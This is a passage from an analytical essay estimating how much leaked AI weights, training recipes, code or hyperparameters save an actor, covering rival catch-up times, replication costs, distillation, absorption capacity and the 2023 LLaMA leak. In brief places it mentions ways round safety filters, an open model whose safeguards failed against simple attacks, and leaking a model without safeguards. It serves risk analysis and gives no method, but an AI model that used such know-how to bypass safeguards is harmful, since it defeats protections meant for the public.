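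Open models could take longer to catch up than in the past. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall up to nine months behind. It cited tighter US rules on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. This is a trade-press projection, and Raschka's later figure does not show such a gap. But if distillation has helped open models catch up, as many believe and several Chinese companies deny, the baseline partly depends on how well closed developers guard their outputs.

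The time a leak saves depends on both the lag and the date of the leak. If a model's weights leak on the day of its public launch and an equally capable open model appears four months later, an actor who would have used the open model gains four months. If the weights leak three months before the launch, the actor gains seven. An actor who has to run the model at home may wait longer for an open equivalent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched leading performance within a year.

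The lag is a much poorer guide to the value of an algorithmic insight. An open developer may reach the same score by another method, so the leaked technique would still not be public and could still improve the next model. Rivals may also discover the technique long before they have the chips to match the model that used it.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers sometimes defend a publication on the ground that another group would soon publish the same thing. The same reasoning can make a leak look harmless. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

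1. Another group will find the same detail, or one that serves the actor just as well.
2. It will do so soon.
3. It will publish the result in a form the actor can use.
4. It would publish whether or not this detail came out.
5. Nothing important will happen before then.

If all five conditions hold, releasing the detail makes little difference. Finding an adequate substitute is often the easiest condition to meet, since an actor who wants a capable model doesn't care whose training recipe produced it. But some details have no general substitute, such as instructions for getting around one company's safety filter. These instructions don't work against a differently built filter, and another group may never have reason to look for them.

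How soon rivals catch up varies widely. R1 came four months after o1-preview, while GPT-4 had no open equal for more than a year. Even with hindsight, Rethink Priorities could not narrow its estimate for GPT-3 beyond 1 to 18 months. Anyone who claims that a rival is weeks away should have specific evidence, such as a preliminary result or a product with the same ability.

The assumption that rivals will publish is even weaker. Gopher existed seven months after GPT-3's publication, but outsiders couldn't use it. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have had the Gopher paper ready nine months before releasing it, and that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months. Both companies seem to have delayed partly to slow wide access to a powerful model. A company that discovers a valuable training method today has the same commercial reasons to hide it as the company that found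 it first. Rivals' discoveries therefore shorten the wait for other rivals more reliably than for outsiders.

One also cannot assume that others would have acted the same way whether or not the detail was released. The Brown students replicated GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it, which supports the argument that the knowledge was coming anyway. GPT-3's publicity is evidence against that argument, since rivals invested in similar models after seeing what it could do. The argument is circular if it relies on projects that the publication or leak itself prompted.

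Finally, a delay of a few months can be useful. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By then, GLM-5.3 was openly available, and it too could build complete exploits without human help. In the researchers' simulated tests, its safeguards failed against simple attacks between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and has an interest in showing that its restraint paid off, and some of the vulnerabilities may not have been fixed. Still, the example shows why withholding a capability can make a difference even if others would have it five months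 later.

The argument that the actor would obtain the detail anyway is strongest when the detail is a general technique, several well-funded groups are close to discovering it, and at least one of them habitually publishes. It is much weaker for the weights of a model that is a large advance, because few groups can produce an equivalent and most of those have reasons to keep its weights private.

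### One decision or a rule for everyone

Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a policy for the whole field applies even when all five premises are true. They count publication by others as one way an actor could get the information anyway ("counterfactual possession"), but leave it out of the decision whether to publish.

For instance, if five research groups have all found the same dangerous method and plan to publish it this month, each can truthfully say that its own paper adds nothing, because the actor will get the method from the other four. But if all five hold back, the actor has to discover the method alone, which takes 24 months on average in the earlier example. Together, the five papers therefore save the actor an average of two years, even though each one saves no time if the others are published.

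The same effect is weaker when the groups haven't yet made the discovery. Suppose each would find and publish the method after 30 months on average. Together, the five groups would publish at a rate of 5/30, or 1/6 per month, so the average wait for outside publication is again six months. The actor's own research still has a rate of 1/24 per month. The expected wait depends on how many groups decide in advance to keep the method secret.

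| Groups that withhold | Actor's expected wait | Added by the latest group to withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.8 months | – |
| 1 | 5.7 months | 0.9 months |
| 2 | 7.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 3 | 9.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 13.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 5 | 24 months | 10.7 months |

A group that withholds the detail alone delays the actor by less than a month. If all five groups withhold it, they delay the actor by 19.2 months, more than four times the sum of their separate effects. Each group's restraint therefore adds the most delay when the other four are also withholding the detail, and if one of them releases it, more than half of the 19.2 months is lost.

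An estimate of what one act caused must still account for what other people would do. Suppose investigators want to know how much a leak helped a gang when all five groups were free to publish. The leak saved the gang an average of 4.8 months of waiting. A figure of 24 months would have been right only if the other groups had kept quiet. A defender who believed the larger figure might spend money on the leak when it would do more good elsewhere.

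The joint effect matters more to a journal, a regulator or a group of companies choosing a common rule. A developer deciding for itself falls between the two, because its choice may influence others. If it expects its restraint to persuade two more groups, it should compare a wait of 9.2 months with one of 4.8, rather than use the 0.9 months it could achieve alone or the 19.2 months it could achieve with everyone.

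### The moving baseline

Risk creep, in which each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, can happen even when developers make careful comparisons. OpenAI's preparations for releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 illustrate this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company emphasized the harm the models would add to existing technology more than it had in earlier releases, because it could do little to intervene after releasing the weights. OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models with closed models and with three open-weight models already available (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

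*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to weapons. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. By this comparison, releasing gpt-oss-120b added little. But the models it was compared with were already close to expert level, and the next developer could cite gpt-oss-120b as another available model when arguing that its own release adds little.

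Suppose a group has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out an attack with existing tools. Three successive releases raise the chance to 8, then 11, then 14 per cent. A rule that permits any release adding less than four percentage points would allow all three, even though together they almost triple the chance.

A closed model is a fair baseline for a new open-weight model only to the extent that the actor could have got past the closed model's safeguards. Even if the two models perform equally well on a benchmark, those safeguards may have kept the actor from making much use of the closed one.

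A comparison that is fair on the day of release can miss later changes. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get round its safeguards. Further fine-tuning can also weaken those safeguards. They recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change materially.

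A leaked detail gives any one actor less of an advantage as open models and published methods catch up, so an estimate should state its date and the alternatives it assumes. The leak may also have helped improve those alternatives, in which case their later availability doesn't show that the leak was harmless. Calculating the uplift twice, once against what is available now and once against what was available at a fixed earlier date, helps guard against this mistake. In the example of the three releases, the last release adds three percentage points to the group's chance when measured against the current baseline, but the chance has risen by nine points since the earlier date.

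## What replication costs and how much a detail saves

An actor that cannot wait for someone to publish a detail has to reproduce the result itself. The *replication cost* is the compute, labour, data and time this takes, and a leak removes part of it. Developers' published cost figures are a poor guide to how much a leak saves, because most cover a single successful training run.

### The final run and the work behind it

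The best-known figure is DeepSeek's estimate, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that training the model cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, or less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Most of the rest went on training the model to handle longer texts, and post-training took only 5,000 hours.

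DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million total for V3 excluded its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The total doesn't include salaries either. V3 depended on the earlier work. Two main features of its design came from the company's previous model, V2, and its post-training used a reasoning model from the R1 series as a teacher. A rival could have replicated V3 for $5.6 million of computing only if it had known exactly what to build and succeeded on the first attempt.

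Some reported costs cover even less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model. That figure covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, but not the earlier pre-training.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a much fuller account for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. To measure the models' environmental impact, the researchers counted the GPU hours used at every stage. The final runs took 1.49 million hours. Failed runs, searches for good settings and other experiments took 6.85 million, or 82 per cent of the total. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, the final runs would cost about $3 million and the whole project $16.7 million. These figures exclude 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the developers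 used to generate training data.

Other studies have found a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies, using stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model.

| Developer or model | Compute covered | Share used by final runs |
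| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | All research on the model | Under 4% |

The company figures include research that never led to a released model, so they probably overstate what it would take to replicate any one model. They are also rough, because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, and because MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are left out of the final runs. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what share of its computing bill for V3 went to the final run, but if it was between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent, the full bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

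For Olmo 3, experiments took 68.5 per cent of the hours in pre-training and more than 91 per cent in every stage of post-training. The share is lower in pre-training because the final run uses more hours than many small tests combined, whereas a final post-training run is short and follows dozens of candidates. Someone who obtained only the post-training settings would therefore skip most of the work at that stage, though post-training takes fewer hours overall than pre-training.

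### Labour, data and time

Compute was by far the largest cost of building the first generation of large language models. Rethink Priorities estimated that an average project to build a model like GPT-3 spent $1.7 million on labour, with a 90 per cent interval of $380,000 to $3.9 million. It put compute at 16 times that amount, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. Collecting GPT-3's raw training data would have cost about $660,000.

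The labour estimate covers salaries but not benefits or recruitment. Ten engineers on $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for a six-month project, but good engineers may insist on a contract of one or two years, which would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Pay has also risen. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic now earn around $350,000, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Newer totals are hard to find, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

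Money is also a poor measure of time. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how long training took instead of a single dollar figure, and describes delays that a price per GPU hour would hide. At one stage of post-training, a search for the right learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, took several days instead of the expected 18 hours because the computers kept failing. For reinforcement learning, the team had to run several experiments for each base model because there is little theory to predict which settings will work.

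A leaked recipe can shorten the search but not the final training run, unless it also makes training more efficient. Meta took about 78 days to replicate GPT-3 as OPT-175B, including 33 days of training. Meta would still have needed those 33 days with perfect instructions.

### Which part of the bill a detail reduces

Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities case studies, used a simple model of a project's computing bill that also shows where a detail can save money:

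computing bill = *Q* × *p* × *D* × *K* / *U*

*Q* is the number of calculations in the final run, and *p* is the rental price per calculation at full chip speed. *D* is the fraction of that price the actor pays, which is lower for those who own their chips or rent them for years. *K* is total compute divided by final-run compute, so it is 5 if the final run uses a fifth of the total. *U* is utilisation, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the actor achieves.

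At 2022 prices, *Q* × *p* for GPT-3 was about $820,000. A leading laboratory might have owned its chips (*D* = 0.3), used half their speed (*U* = 0.5) and needed only as much compute for experiments as for the final run (*K* = 2). It would have paid $820,000 × 0.3 × 2 / 0.5, or about $1 million. A less experienced team might have rented chips (*D* = 0.63), with *U* = 0.3 and *K* = 5, and paid about $8.6 million.

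Talent and compute can partly substitute for each other. Rethink Priorities estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 on a total computing budget of $2 million (90 per cent interval $0.5 million to $5 million). With $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), about four people with two years of relevant experience could have done it, because they could have afforded more failures. Cottier was 70 per cent confident that these conclusions were roughly right. He acknowledged that he had modelled utilisation as rising in step with a team's experience, which isn't really the case.

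Different details change different terms. Good training code increases *U*, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the cost by 40 per cent. A tested recipe reduces *K*, and lowering it from 5 to 2 cuts the cost by 60 per cent. An algorithmic insight can reduce *Q*. For example, DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should train smaller models on more data cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds.

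These savings multiply, so someone with all three details would pay 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.33, or about 8 per cent, of the original cost. The leading laboratory in the example already has the better values of *U* and *K*, so it would gain only from the third detail.

Few actors could get the full saving. An industry researcher told Cottier that every company has somewhat different hardware and has to design its training around it. Code written for one cluster may therefore run poorly on another, and whoever obtains it has to spend time and compute adapting it.

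### Estimates for individual details

The only detailed estimates of how much individual details save are Cottier's, from 2022. They cover two attempts to replicate GPT-3. Meta's produced OPT-175B, and EleutherAI's produced a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Detail | Project | Effect | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hyperparameters | A replica of GPT-3 | Saved 8% of total compute | 1% to 20% |
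| GPT-3's hyperparameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Code for training GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Would have saved 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Code for training GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Would have saved 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them | GPT-NeoX-20B | Their absence cost 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The 8 per cent figure shows how much these estimates depend on judgement. Cottier first guessed that finding good hyperparameters took 35 per cent of a project's compute. A researcher who had trained large models at an industry laboratory put it at "maybe 10%". Cottier gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, which produced an estimate of about 16 per cent. He then halved it, because developers without GPT-3's settings could have started from those published for similar models. This counterfactual correction matters as much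 as the first guess. He estimated the saving at $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

For code, Cottier looked at how long the teams had worked. EleutherAI began its public code repository in December 2020 and released its model in February 2022. Even allowing for hardware differences, he thought that having OpenAI's code would have saved the team more than a month. But most of the contributors worked far less than full time, so a professional team would have lost less time without the code. Meta's log covered only about 11 weeks, and the company had many more experienced engineers, so it had less time to save. The same code was worth about four times as much to EleutherAI, the weaker team, as to Meta.

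Data delayed EleutherAI less than training software did, because collecting and cleaning text is easier than writing efficient code. The team made its own dataset, the Pile, without outside funding. Removing duplicates alone took several days, so Cottier inferred that the whole process took at least ten times as long. Meta later used part of the Pile for OPT-175B, which may have saved the company more than a week.

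He was more doubtful that old code would help the top developers. He was 90 per cent confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up their future releases by no more than a month, since they already had their own code. He made an exception for code that contained a major improvement they didn't know about.

One analyst estimated these numbers from team sizes, logs and interviews. Nobody repeated the projects with and without the detail. The intervals express his uncertainty and are not statistical margins of error. The estimates are still useful as a record of how a careful person reasoned from that evidence. Anyone who cites the 8 per cent figure should also cite its range, because the top is 20 times the bottom.

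### What has changed since 2022

The case studies treated OPT-175B as a successful replica of GPT-3, but Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer class it as one. Its estimated computing cost of $6 million, including experiments, may therefore be too low for a model that matched GPT-3.

Training has also become more complicated. Morrison and colleagues had previously found that experiments took about half the compute in projects focused on pre-training, compared with 82 per cent for Olmo 3. They attribute the rise to the number of stages, each of which has its own settings. A pipeline with only pre-training has one major cycle of experiments, whereas Olmo 3's had at least six. Cottier's 8 per cent covers the hyperparameters of a model with almost no post-training, so a complete modern recipe could save considerably more.

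A trick that sped up the generation of long practice answers during training would save more now than in 2022, when few developers trained models this way. Post-training the larger reasoning version of Olmo 3 took 96,561 GPU hours, compared with 7,128 for the version that only follows instructions, excluding a stage that both versions shared. Most of the extra energy went on generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. The chips that updated the model's weights were idle about three-quarters of the time while they waited for these answers.

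Other changes reduce the value of a leak. Olmo 3's developers have published its architecture and training in full, and DeepSeek has described V3's methods at length. An actor can start from these instead of GPT-3's sparse documentation. The saving from a secret recipe is only what it adds to the best public one, as in Cottier's halving of the 16 per cent figure.

If followers can skip experiments by learning from leaders, final training runs should take up a larger share of their compute. Denain and Wu found some support for this in MiniMax's figures but not in Z.ai's, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI takes both Chinese companies' heavy spending on experiments as a sign that borrowed ideas don't remove the need for experiments. But the companies may be experimenting because the leaders have kept the most useful details secret, in which case a leak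 would save them a great deal.

### Turning a saving into time

A detail that saves money can also save time, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability keeps falling. An actor that can't afford a project today may be able to afford it later, and a detail that makes the project cheaper lets the actor afford it sooner.

Suppose the project costs *C* today, the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, and the actor has a fixed budget *B*. After *t* years the project costs *C*/*k*^*t*. The actor can begin when this equals *B*:

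*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*k*)

A detail that saves a share *s* of the cost reduces *C* to (1 − *s*)*C*. Subtracting the new waiting time from the old one gives

time saved = −ln(1 − *s*) / ln(*k*)

With a *k* of 3, an actor with $1 million would wait 25 months to afford a $10 million project. If a leaked detail halves the cost, the wait falls to about 17.5 months, a saving of 7.6 months. The saving doesn't depend on *C* or *B*, so an actor with $100,000 would also save 7.6 months, although it would wait much longer overall.

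Cottier's estimate of 8 per cent gives a saving of about 28 days, and his interval of 1 to 20 per cent gives a range of about 3 to 74 days. These savings are small for a full set of hyperparameters.

Small cost savings therefore bring a project forward only slightly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen or leaked insights could "compress years of AI progress". With a *k* of 3, bringing a project forward by two years means cutting its cost by eight-ninths, or 89 per cent. A thief who took a leading developer's whole stock of methods might save that much, but a single training setting would not be enough.

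The formula applies in full only to an actor that can't yet afford the project even with the detail. In the example of the $10 million project, an actor with $12 million can start today either way, so the detail saves it $5 million but no time. An actor with $8 million can start today with the detail and would have to wait 2.4 months without it, so it saves only those 2.4 months. The detail also saves less time if the actor's budget is growing. If the budget doubles every year, *k* is in effect 6 instead of 3, and halving the cost saves 4.6 months.

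Stolen weights remove the cost of developing a model but not the cost of using it. Rethink Priorities estimated that the largest practical use of a model like GPT-3 would cost 20 per cent as much in compute as developing it, with an interval of 10 to 68 per cent. If development costs 100 units, an actor that had to pay for both would spend 120 without the weights and 20 with them, a saving of 83 per cent. If both costs fall threefold a year, waiting about 20 months would save as much. The weights would save a smaller operation a larger share of its total cost. Using BLOOM, an open model of similar size, to produce text equal to 1 per cent of all tweets for a year would have cost about $160,000 in compute.

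All these results assume that the actor would otherwise have built the model itself. If the actor could have downloaded an equivalent open-weight model after four months, neither the halved cost nor the stolen weights could have saved it more than about four months.

### How fast costs fall

The answer depends heavily on *k*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which they round to three. On this estimate, a detail that halves the compute needed saves about eight months.

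The history of GPT-3 gives a cruder estimate. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million in 2020 (interval $5 million to $33 million) and that OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million two years later ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). That is a sevenfold fall, or a factor of about 2.7 a year. Including experiments, the cost fell from $49 million to $6 million, or by a factor of 2.9 a year. These rates are less precise than they look because they use the central estimates. Opposite ends of the intervals for the final runs give annual factors from 1.5 to 4.7.

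The two approaches agree by coincidence, because the first counts only better algorithms, while in the second Cottier attributes most of the fall to hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 used for GPT-3 and cost about as much to rent. Meta also reported 47 per cent utilisation, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-3.

An actor that waits benefits from both better algorithms and better chips, so *k* should be the product of the two rates, or about 7.5. At that rate, halving the cost would save only about four months. But a jump as large as the one from the V100 to the A100 may not come every two years. Adding DeepMind's finding about smaller models to the GPT-3 comparison gives a 21-fold fall in cost by late 2022, or about 3.3-fold a year. That estimate leaves out every other algorithmic improvement, so the rate for the period may lie between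 3.3 and 7.5.

| Yearly fall in cost (*k*) | Detail saves 8% | Detail saves 50% | Detail saves 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 75 days | 20.5 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 44 days | 12 months | 28 months |
| 3 | 28 days | 7.6 months | 17.6 months |
| 5 | 19 days | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 13 days | 3.6 months | 8.4 months |

When costs fall quickly, a leak is less valuable because the actor would soon have been able to afford the project anyway. Falling costs also make the world more dangerous overall, since everyone can afford such projects sooner.

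The value of *k* differs between actors. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer, save more compute as training runs get larger, so an average rate drawn from large models may be too high for a group that trains small ones. Outsiders also benefit only from methods they can find out about. If leading developers keep more of their improvements secret, costs will fall more slowly for outsiders than for the developers, and each leak will save outsiders more time. A leak that halves the cost saves a year at a *k* of 2, compared with 7.6 months at a *k* of 3.

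### Copying techniques and training on outputs

An actor can skip some of the steps its predecessor took, for instance by reconstructing a technique from public clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

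Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, gives a developer some of that model's abilities without its weights or training recipe. Epoch AI examined how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up, and found distillation the most promising route. It concluded, from evidence it called "patchy", that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several times over, but not tenfold.

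The savings depend on what the copy has to do. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on R1's outputs. The trained models matched much of R1's mathematical ability but fell further short of it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion weights | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion weights | 92.8% | 49.1% |
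| Copy with 1.5 billion weights | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI calculated that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and hundreds or more on MATH. Broader evidence suggests smaller gains. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of several possible reasons.

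Distillation doesn't need much data, and about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. In 2022, OpenAI charged about $4,000 for 150 million words (about 200 million tokens) from GPT-3. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost roughly $80,000. Prices vary widely by model, and an actor also has to pay for training, but the sum is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges, more than either of the others. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, which works out at about 7,700 per exchange. It cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.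 Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in its claims about how much data they took. Those claims do not establish how much compute or time the data saved.

The evidence against Z.ai is weaker. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this finding little weight because a model can learn to do this from AI-generated text on the web.

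Distillation has limits that affect the value of a leak. A very small model can't hold all of a large model's knowledge. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use, and developers can withhold their strongest models from the public. Copying answers also doesn't fully replace reinforcement learning. A developer that wants broad reasoning ability will probably still have to build the practice tasks and run that training itself, so a leaked recipe for this stage would still be valuable.

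If distillation is available, the baseline should include it. Suppose a project would cost $10 million from scratch but $3 million with distillation, and a leaked recipe would cut the from-scratch cost by 40 per cent, or $4 million. If the recipe only replaces experiments that distillation already makes unnecessary, it saves nothing. If it makes the remaining work 40 per cent cheaper, it saves $1.2 million. In that second case, the recipe saves as much time as it would without distillation, provided the actor still has to wait for costs to fall, because the formula depends on the share of the cost saved, not the dollar amount.

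Distillation saves the most when the goal is one narrow ability, which is often all a harmful project needs. But an actor can't train on answers that the better model refuses to give. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, which deprived imitators of useful training material. Leaking those hidden records, or a version of a model without safeguards, could save such an actor more than leaking the original training recipe.

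## Whether the actor can use the detail

A leaked detail saves time or money only for an actor that can use it. A fraud gang might not understand a secret training recipe, and a university team might understand it but lack the chips to run it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this ability absorption and application capacity, and they treat it, along with counterfactual possession, as a factor in how much an attacker gains. Here, *absorption capacity* covers both understanding a detail and applying it.

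### What else the actor needs

Before potential attackers can use a detail, they have to come across it, read it and see what it is good for. A paper full of equations will reach fewer of them than a working program. Governments can also miss the value of information they already have. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what early nuclear history suggests about AI, quotes the historian David Holloway, who thought that espionage would have helped the Soviet atomic bomb project even more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to wartime intelligence.

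The actor also needs whatever the detail leaves out. Shevlane and Dafoe use the word *sufficiency* for how much of the necessary knowledge and equipment a disclosure supplies. Some secrets are almost sufficient. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a manager at the Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, who passed the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which only had to charge less to make use of it. A recipe for training a large model is far from sufficient, because its new owner still needs chips, data and engineers.

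The other resources an actor lacks limit the uplift from a leaked detail. Suppose a group needs a training recipe, a cluster of chips and an experienced team. It has a 20 per cent chance of getting the chips and, if it gets them, a 50 per cent chance of hiring the team. Even a perfect recipe can't raise its chance of success above 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If the group had a 40 per cent chance of finding an adequate recipe by itself, its chance of success without the leak was 4 per cent, and the uplift is six percentage points.

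A detail helps most when it fits what the actor already has. After the war, the Western Allies controlled the world's best uranium ore. The ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a simple "gun-type" bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been slow and expensive. Plutonium doesn't work in a gun-type bomb. It needs an implosion design, in which explosives compress a core, and Soviet spies obtained this design from two different sources. It would have been less useful to a country with plenty of good ore. Similarly, an AI developer that is short of chips would gain more from a method that saves compute than from a new source of data.

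Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" presents Grover, a fake-news generator, and a system to detect its output. Filtering Grover's articles with the detector left ones that were harder to spot, unless the detector could train on many of them. A propagandist with the detector could have done the same filtering.

### The skill that documents leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have but can't fully write down, such as a glass-blower's feel for when the glass is ready. The best-known argument that it matters in weapons work is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who used computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave. The programs were approximations, so the designers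 needed judgement to decide when to trust them. They developed that judgement by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with the results of test explosions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that later nuclear powers had to partly reinvent the bomb, even when they had information from an earlier programme. They also suggested that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, the skill would die out and nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". The Nth Country Experiment is some evidence against giving tacit knowledge too much weight. Its young physicists designed a bomb without having apprenticed in weapons design, but they didn't have to build it.

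AI research also involves tacit knowledge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the "taste" for worthwhile problems that doctoral students develop by watching a supervisor react to their ideas. A spy can't acquire that taste by photographing documents. The essay suggests that choosing training data likely takes tacit knowledge too. It also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who strongly believes in progress through larger models but warned against underestimating the "tweaking and special sauce" needed to copy one.

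The obvious way to transfer tacit knowledge is to move the person who has it. Soviet intelligence brought some of its atomic spies to the Soviet Union, but distrust limited their usefulness. AI companies can simply hire one another's staff, so a departing researcher may be more useful to a rival than the documents she could have copied.

A lack of tacit knowledge is a strong barrier to using a stolen idea, a weaker one to using stolen code, and hardly any barrier to using stolen weights. Code records some of this knowledge without anyone having to explain it. For example, an engineer may choose a learning rate by feel, but the number ends up in a configuration file. Finished weights contain the results of all the judgements made in training, so someone can run the model without any of the skill that produced it.

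### The Goldilocks zone

The least able actors can't use a detail, and the most able would have worked it out anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe say that those who gain most are in a *Goldilocks zone* between the two, able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. If anyone who could discover a detail could also use it, a simple subtraction gives the size of the effect:

chance that the detail makes the difference = chance the actor can use it − chance it would have produced it anyway

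The invented percentages below show how the zone shifts with the kind of detail. In each cell, the first number is the chance that the actor can use the detail, and the second is the chance that the actor could produce it on their own.

| Actor | New training insight | Training code, with the paper already public | Weights of a large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone amateur | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
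| Small skilled team | 20 − 1 = 19 | 70 − 20 = 50 | 80 − 0 = 80 |
| Company with its own cluster | 90 − 20 = 70 | 95 − 85 = 10 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Leading developer | 100 − 80 = 20 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 95 = 5 |

The insight helps the company most, because it has the staff and chips to use the idea but probably wouldn't have thought of it. The code helps the small team most, just as GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI more time than it would have saved Meta. The weights also help the small team most, and help the amateur less because they may not be able to afford to run the model.

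Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge. Independent discovery can then be left out of the calculation, and the zone extends upwards to include almost everyone who can apply the knowledge, even very capable organisations. In the "script kiddie" case, named after hackers' slang for people who run attack programs they don't understand, using the knowledge takes almost no skill, so the zone extends downwards. The right exploit code can make a software flaw this easy to attack. The weights of an exceptional model that runs on a laptop would combine the two cases, because almost anyone could use weights that almost nobody could make.

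The number of people at each level also matters. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and two leading developers might misuse the large model in the table. On average, the weights would make the difference for 200 of the amateurs and 0.1 of the developers. A leading developer could do far more damage than an amateur, so a full estimate would weight each group by the harm each member could cause.

The range of actors who can use a detail also changes over time. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that less capable attackers find it hard to apply a paper published without code or tools, but that such a paper often prompts other people to build them.

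### The LLaMA leak

This happened within days when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February. It published a paper on how it had trained them and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anybody could then download them.

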